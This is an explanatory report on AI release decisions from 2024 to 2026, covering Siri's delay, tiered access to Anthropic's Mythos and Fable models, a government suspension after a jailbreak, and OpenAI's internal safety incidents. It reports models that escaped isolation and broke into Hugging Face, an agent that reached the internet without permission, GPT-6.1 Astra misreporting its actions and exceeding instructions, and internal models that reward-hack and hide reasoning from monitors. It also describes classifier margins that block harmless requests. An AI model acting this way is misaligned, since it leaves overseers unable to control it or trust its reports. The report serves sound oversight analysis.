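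Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggested that this objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, because OpenAI had known the advisers' view since January and decided to continue anyway. But the company was also cutting other side projects that week, including its video app Sora, so it might have dropped the adult mode even if everyone had considered it safe.

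In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that avoids romantic language and doesn't claim to have feelings. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the company would apply this version to every user under 18 it could detect, so the protection also depends on how well OpenAI predicts age. In September the adult mode still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotic content remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

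### Apple holds back its new Siri

In June 2024, Apple showed a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would draw on a user's personal information and carry out tasks in apps. On March 7, 2025, the company said the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025).

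At an internal meeting, Apple's Siri chief explained the decision to delay new features. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes Bloomberg's report on the leaked details. The features worked properly only two thirds to 80% of the time. The Siri chief said they were "not quite ready to go to the general public", even though competitors might have launched them. At those rates, someone who made five requests would have only a 13% to 33% chance that all of them would work.

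MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Personalized Siri Features Have Still Yet to Launch* (2025) reported that in June Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the original design for the features was too limited to meet the company's standards and that Apple had switched to a second one. Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, told an interviewer that releasing a product with an unacceptable error rate would have disappointed customers more than the delay did. He said he would make the same decision again, according to The Verge.

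Google had launched Bard with a warning that it would make mistakes. But Siri was also supposed to act for the user, and a warning is little help once an assistant has sent a message to the wrong person. Apple's tests measured exactly what it had promised customers, so its managers did not have to decide whether a vague doubt outweighed a good score.

An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that "the end of the Siri runway is coming up fast". Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that the new Siri was still unfinished in March 2026 and that Apple had postponed a smart home display that depended on it. Apple had originally planned to sell the display in spring 2025.

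### What moved each decision

| Decision | Evidence the company already had | What came shortly before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Apple delays Siri, March 2025 | Features failed 20% to 33% of the time | The same test results |
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease | Two days of complaints from users |
| Meta bars teenagers from user-made companions, late 2024 | Staff warnings | Lobbying by staff and senior executives |
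| Meta blocks sexual role-play for minors in Meta AI, 2025 | Staff warnings and red-team results | The Journal's test conversations |
| Meta deletes the rules on romance with children, August 2025 | The rules themselves | Questions from Reuters |
| Meta removes teenagers' access to companions, January 2026 | All of the above | An approaching trial |
| OpenAI shelves the adult mode, March 2026 | Advisers' objections and age-prediction errors | Investors' doubts and lawsuits over users' deaths |

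The order of events suggests but does not prove that journalists' questions led to the changes, since a company may already have been planning a change when a journalist called. The evidence is strongest for Meta's written rules, because Meta acknowledged removing the passages after receiving questions. It is weaker for the January 2026 decision, which Meta presented as a pause while it built a new version.

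Test results were enough to stop a launch only at Apple. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some people's doubts, partly because its test results were favorable. The age-prediction errors counted against the adult mode, but OpenAI knew about them while it was still planning to launch.

Staff objections succeeded without outside pressure only once, when Meta's safety staff won the support of senior executives. The resulting limit was narrow and still left Meta AI open to teenagers. Journalists achieved more with much the same evidence. The Journal's test conversations confirmed many of the safety staff's conclusions, so the main difference was that Meta's customers and critics were about to read them.

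Lawsuits probably influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve the adult mode. The company faced at least eight claims that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in the week it shelved the plan, it told investors that these claims were among the main risks to its business. Executives could use a lawsuit to estimate what a harm might cost the company, which they could not do with the advisers' warning about emotional dependence.

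No regulator appears to have ordered any of these changes, although the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, and several states had passed or proposed age-verification laws. The timing therefore depended on when the evidence became public. The Journal published its article fifteen months after Sinha's message, and Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions two years after the message.

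## 2026: access in tiers because of what models can do

The staff and advisers who objected to romantic and flattering chatbots worried about what the chatbots said to people. In 2026, however, the most important limits on new models were imposed because some models had become very good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and because developers feared that the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

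A chatbot's skill at finding software flaws is harder to deal with than its tendency to flatter users. Everyone benefits if a developer trains out flattery, but a bank repairing its systems and a thief breaking into them need much the same help. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore put more effort into choosing who could use the skill.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. Willison described it as a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of serious flaws that attackers could exploit, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic hadn't trained it on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. Other developers were training their models in the same skills,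 so Anthropic could expect them to get similar results.

Anthropic gave the model to partners for defensive use, in what it called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It argued that such abilities would soon spread to less careful people, and that defenders should use the time before then.

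Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. People now struggled to verify the flaws, tell the software's maintainers and write patches as fast as the flaws were being found.

According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries and required each to meet its security standards first. Anthropic wrote in the same post that before releasing a model this capable to the public, it needed safeguards that reliably prevented misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them yet.

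This condition was clearer than the one OpenAI had set for GPT-2, though Anthropic didn't say what test result would satisfy it. Less than three weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic decided it had met the condition and released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a model for general use.

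### One model, two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, using the same underlying model for both. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Earlier staged releases had usually given the first users an unfinished or smaller model. In this release, both groups got the finished model at the same time, but the public version refused more requests.

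Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous hacking requests and block the reply. Classifiers can miss things, so Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It called these extra blocked requests a safety margin and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who slips slightly past the classifiers then usually gets only something harmless from inside the margin.

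The margin annoys honest users because it blocks some harmless requests. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10 million coding requests a day, and 1,000 of them come from attackers. A narrow margin stops 99% of the attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests, while a wide one stops 99.9% and blocks 5%. The wide margin stops nine more attacks a day but also blocks about 400,000 more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocked request wastes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, the wide margin is worthwhile only if the extra attacks it stops would have done more than about $4,400 of damage each, on average. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could easily do that much damage, but most petty fraud would not.

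### The executive order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing a model.

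As worded, the threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. The developer's own safety framework would remain the main check on such a model.

On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The consulting firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden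 risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. Three less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are correct, cutting off Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers have access to the models and can repeat the comparison if they have the prompts. The government published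 no competing analysis.

A short stop still had some justification, because on June 12 nobody could be sure how much else the technique would unlock, and a company can't take back a working attack once someone has it. That justification weakened with each day of testing, but the controls lasted until June 30. Anthropic had said from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

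The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

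Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. If the scale had been agreed by June, the company and the government could at least have debated the jailbreak using the same four criteria.

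### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it began with what it called a small group of trusted partners (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organizations, all approved by the government. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information (cited in McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).

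OpenAI's announcement gives two reasons for the limit. The company wrote in one passage that it started small because the government asked, and in another that it chose a phased release because the model was a large step up in ability and no benchmark can capture every possible use. Altman's post that day began "Bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the government's request evidently changed the plan.

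The model had not reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to have its own models search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

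OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, but twenty customers were too few to show much. Even if none of them had run into a particular problem, it could still affect up to about 14% of similar customers, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users and people defending their own systems.

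Axios reported that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8. The twelve-day delay was short compared with GPT-2's nine months, but outsiders had not seen any test that the model had to pass, so the next developer couldn't plan for one.

### Is this licensing?

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had made until then. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of the article, attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One person said future partner lists would need explicit approval. A White House official denied this and said decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies."

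Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, thinks the companies have little real choice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government sets a standard, has a say over who gets early access, and has shown that it can remove a model from the market. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government did this to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

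Just Security argued that the administration couldn't impose a permit system without a law to support it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But the government already has the power to impose export controls, and a court can help only a company that is willing to sue and wait, whereas Anthropic complied the same evening. Tillipman (2026) notes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal agencies can also apply quieter pressure by making participation a condition of buying a company's products.

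Conner's description of the system as licensing in practice seems right for the summer of 2026. On paper, a developer could refuse the government's request and launch anyway. But none is known to have tried since June, and after the Fable 5 episode, one that did would likely face serious consequences.

What came afterward is harder to judge because the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether participating companies could share models with other governments.

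Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines one political party's national committee getting a new model before an election while the other party's committee doesn't. He has no evidence that anything like this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk", so Anthropic's customers had reason to wonder about the administration's motives. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

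The change adds a decision-maker whom employees may not be able to reach. A tester who thought GPT-5.6 was unready, or that the delay was pointless, could argue with OpenAI's executives, but no published procedure let the tester raise either objection with the officials approving customers.

### The fall releases

Google made its Gemini 4 Argon model generally available on October 13, the day Lawfare published Conner's article, and announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated Argon as a covered model.

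On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again one model with two levels of safeguards. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is open to everyone and has strong protections in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. In June, Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group of security partners.

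| Model | Who got it first | Main condition | What opened access further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organizations, later about 150 more | Defensive security work | New safeguards, which allowed the public Fable 5 after nine weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | A small number of Glasswing partners | Defensive security work | Government approval, after the export controls |
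| GPT-5.6, June | Around 20 organizations | Government approval of each customer | Government clearance after 12 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Organizations that apply and qualify | Work in cybersecurity or biomedical research | Nothing announced; Fable 5.2 was public from the first day |

The two-level design settles the question of how long to make everyone wait, which had been a problem for staged releases since GPT-2. Most people can have the new model at once, and the developer can restrict the riskiest functions for as long as it likes. The design works only if the safeguards hold and the developer checks applicants properly. A criminal who gets a job at an approved company, or steals its password, can use the version with fewer protections.

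### How much time defenders gain

The case for tiers is that defenders can repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders make repairs and how soon someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag for downloadable models at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have expected a downloadable equivalent in October or November.

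Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and can patch 250 a week. In the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, they would fix 2,250. In six and a half months, or about 28 weeks, they would fix 7,000 and leave 3,000 for attackers to find. If they could patch 500 a week, they would finish in 20 weeks, with two months to spare. More programmers to write and check patches would help them fix flaws faster, but doubling the number of partners who search for flaws would not.

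Volunteers maintain much of the software on which large companies depend, and receiving many accurate bug reports doesn't give them more time to fix the bugs. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to organizations that maintain open-source software therefore looks small beside the $100 million in credits for using the model. Patches can also reveal flaws, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

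The estimate of six to seven months is also only an average for one skill. CNBC reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 when it came out on July 17, just over five weeks after Fable 5's launch. CNBC compared general performance, and an open model can lag further behind in hacking than in other work. Still, a defender planning repairs would be unwise to count on having the full seven months.

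David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, cited Kimi K3 in arguing against the government's limits. He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules" if the United States slows itself down. He has a point about GPT-5.6, whose 12-day delay may have hurt American users more than it hindered attackers. His argument is weaker against giving defenders a head start, because a rival's progress makes quick repairs more urgent.

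Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose permanent tiers assigned by independent bodies. These bodies would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest rating on any of these would decide its tier. Students could download weak models freely, while only vetted organizations could use the strongest, through interfaces that log their activity. Toh and Jain would forbid publishing the weights of the strongest models, because people can remove a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. The scheme would work well if every capable developer joined it, but if one country's laboratories keep publishing their weights, it would mostly restrict people who obey the rules.

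### Who is left outside

Tiers also favor large firms. Anthropic's first partners included some of the richest companies, and several of them sell security products or compete with smaller companies that got no access. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the executive order as voluntary but warned, in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that its review process could become a gatekeeping system that favors established companies.

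It makes sense to give the largest companies access first because their fixes reach so many users. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in an operating system, a small clinic that installs the update benefits without using the model itself. Fifty well-chosen partners can therefore protect far more people than fifty chosen at random. But Microsoft won't fix the custom booking system that a relative wrote for the clinic in 2011, and an attacker with an open model can read that code as easily as any other.

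Such small organizations probably struggle less with price than with getting an invitation and finding someone who can tell whether the results are right. At Mythos Preview's rates of $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $125 per million written, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. The executive order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The fairness of the system depends more on whether these organizations got the tools in time than on how many large companies joined Glasswing.

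### Where hallucination stands

Hallucination had little part in these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI said they limited access because of what the models could do in an attack, and false answers aren't part of the executive order's threshold. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, but it didn't cite hallucination as a reason for holding back GPT-5.6. Apple's Siri, still unfinished in March 2026 because it failed too many requests, is the clearest recent case of a company waiting for a product to become reliable.

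Kalai and colleagues found in 2026 that the problem persists, but published hallucination rates need careful reading because testers calculate them differently. For example, one chatbot might get 60 of 100 questions right, get 30 wrong and decline 10, while another gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Their hallucination rates are 30% and 10% of all questions, but 75% and 20% of the questions they didn't answer correctly. A company can truthfully advertise whichever rate suits it, and a reviewer who sets a limit of 25% has to say which calculation it applies to.

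False statements also matter to the security work that the tiers were meant to support. When a model hallucinates a flaw, a maintainer has to spend time finding out that it doesn't exist. If a team can check 100 reports a week and 40 are false, it has only 60 real flaws to patch, however many the model has found. Cutting the false reports to 10 would give it 90, even if the model got no better at hacking.

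## August to December 2026: staff object to models that are not yet public

From August 2026, the main disputes were about models that only developers' own staff and systems could use. OpenAI paused training twice and abandoned a release. Staff resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, and some employees argued that certain models should never be released outside the company.

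### OpenAI pauses training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from isolation during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

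On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its next major model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

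OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity with every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This takes about 20% as much computing as running the model. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The investigators also read the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that this reasoning doesn't always reveal the model's real goals.

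In the next incident, on September 20, an agent in training gained unauthorized, limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures. If this was one of the most serious alerts, stopping the work took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

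OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. By November it had a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to decide whether to give the order. The system now also stops a job automatically, without waiting for an order, if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

Neither pause stopped OpenAI from selling models it had already trained. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company released two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September incident.

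### Why OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

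The company planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the new model. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse at staying within what users had asked, continuing without permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even if that might be unsafe.

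Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because users can undo an unauthorized action if the model reports it honestly. Suppose, with invented figures, that each model handles 10 million tasks a day. The older model exceeds its instructions in one task in 2,000 and hides this 5% of the time, which gives 250 hidden cases a day. The newer one exceeds them in one task in 1,000 and hides it 20% of the time, which gives 2,000. That is eight times as many, because the first rate doubled and the second quadrupled.

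After a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI took that promise seriously. This time the tests measured the fault, so the researchers didn't have to persuade executives to trust their feeling over a good score, as the testers had to in 2025.

OpenAI may also have lost fairly little by the decision. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, and it expected its later models to be more capable than the one it gave up. The same decision might be much harder if a rival had just released a better model.

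Kanchwala noted in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the Journal's report didn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse. Outsiders need the names and scores to judge how far the model fell short and to check whether OpenAI holds its next model to the same standard.

Jain explained the decision in public but may not have made it. If OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, its executives made the final choice after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave the company credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The public had no say in this decision and would have had none if the same executives had approved the model.

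OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model by December. Giving GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 the same tests of honesty and of staying within instructions would be the best way to learn whether the company had fixed the two faults. A better overall safety score would be weaker evidence, because improvements elsewhere could raise it even if the model still misreported its actions.

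### Whether to leave or stay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

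Both men objected to how a company was run, which is harder to answer than an objection to a single model. OpenAI could point to the release it had just cancelled, but a company can stop one bad launch and still have a culture that makes another likely.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, published an essay urging people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. One reason to leave is that safety researchers may help a company build stronger models faster, and their presence may reassure customers and governments more than it should. People who leave can also criticize the company more freely, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement like the ones OpenAI used until 2024.

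The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is an argument for staying at the company, since employees found the problems in testing and the public never got the model. Someone has to run those tests, and if the most cautious people leave, their replacements may be less willing to report bad news. Some employees also criticize the pace of development without resigning. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

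Whether a researcher should stay or leave depends partly on who would take the job next. Suppose a researcher has a 4% chance each year of stopping a launch that would do $500 million of damage, and a replacement would have a 1% chance. By staying, the researcher prevents $15 million more in expected damage a year than the replacement would. Leaving is better only if the researcher's work also helps the company do more than $15 million of harm a year.

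If many researchers left at once, OpenAI would find it harder to replace them. It might then have to delay a launch because nobody could complete the required tests. It might instead shorten or automate the tests, in which case the departures would only have removed the people most likely to object.

### The firing of three safety staff

Around October 1, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organization that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

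OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on. On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to the company's leadership. The Information had published an article on September 1 about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor Astra. In the letter, they denied leaking those concerns to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They wrote that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

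The company replied the next morning that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons for the firings.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him in conversation, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she had asked the company's technical staff to remove it, but they hadn't.

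Neither reply fully answers the accusation. Korbak's job could have required him to talk to METR while limiting what he could share. Wang may have had permission to open the mailbox, but that doesn't show whether she read anything in it after the recruiting ended. OpenAI's statement is even weaker, because "sensitive information" could mean either a trade secret or an embarrassing fact about safety. The written policy, the email access records and Korbak's messages to METR would settle most of this, and OpenAI presumably has all three.

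Other employees have to decide what to do without seeing any of it. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, but Korbak says the company told him that his firing was linked to METR. A colleague who believes him will be careful about talking to outside assessors. Even a colleague who believes OpenAI may not know exactly what Korbak did wrong, and so may avoid conversations that the rules allow.

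### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* cites more than two dozen sources familiar with employees' debates on the question.

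The sources said these models were far more powerful than anything the public could use. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Sources also said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

They gave two technical reasons. The first was that as models improve, they get better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The second was that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, the monitoring that OpenAI extended in August may be least effective on the most advanced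 models, where it is most needed.

Two dozen sources is a lot for an article about private debates, but that number doesn't show how common their views are. Worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist, and some of the people Mills cited worked outside the two companies. The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

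An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the companies have models they can't yet safely release.

### The case for keeping the strongest models internal

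Some people in these debates want the companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. Customers would get products for business, science or mathematics instead of direct access to the models. For example, a pharmaceutical company might send in a research problem and receive a list of promising molecules.

Criminals could then no longer type requests into the model or search for a jailbreak. Staff could check results before sending them out, and the company could stop using the model without cutting off millions of customers. It would still have to protect the weights from theft, as it does with a public model.

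Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed that this would be enough, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use a model. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this, because a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of the damage. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain making a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra. She said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe whether a model was "in the company" or with users.

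Internal use can be riskier than public use in some ways. Models that OpenAI's staff use can access the company's source code, internal messages and the systems it runs on. Its researchers also combine models on a scale that few customers could afford, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

In a hypothetical example, a public model handles a billion tasks a day, an internal one handles a million, and both fail at the same rate. The internal model does less total harm only if its average failure does less than 1,000 times as much damage as the public model's. Most internal failures would be well below that threshold. But an internal model that hid a flaw in the code used to train or monitor its successors could affect every later model and every customer who used one.

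Keeping models internal would also leave outsiders with less evidence. Thousands of strangers tested Bing's chatbot and Bard in their first days, and their complaints were public. With an internal model, only employees and people the company invited in would see the faults. The company could meanwhile use the model to build stronger ones and get further ahead of everyone else. If it never planned a launch, a review tied only to launch would never happen.

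OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly allows for this. It requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". But this requirement covers only particular dangerous capabilities, and a model could deceive its users without having any of them.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

The new requirements that OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned begin before a model is released outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides model development into research, staff use and outside release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

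| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Outside release | A much larger range of users, tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigations of misuse |

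OpenAI isolates new models during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Isolation is no longer possible once employees use a model for real work, so testers first check whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether they can monitor it effectively. They also replay records of staff using OpenAI's coding assistant to see how the new model would have behaved on the same work.

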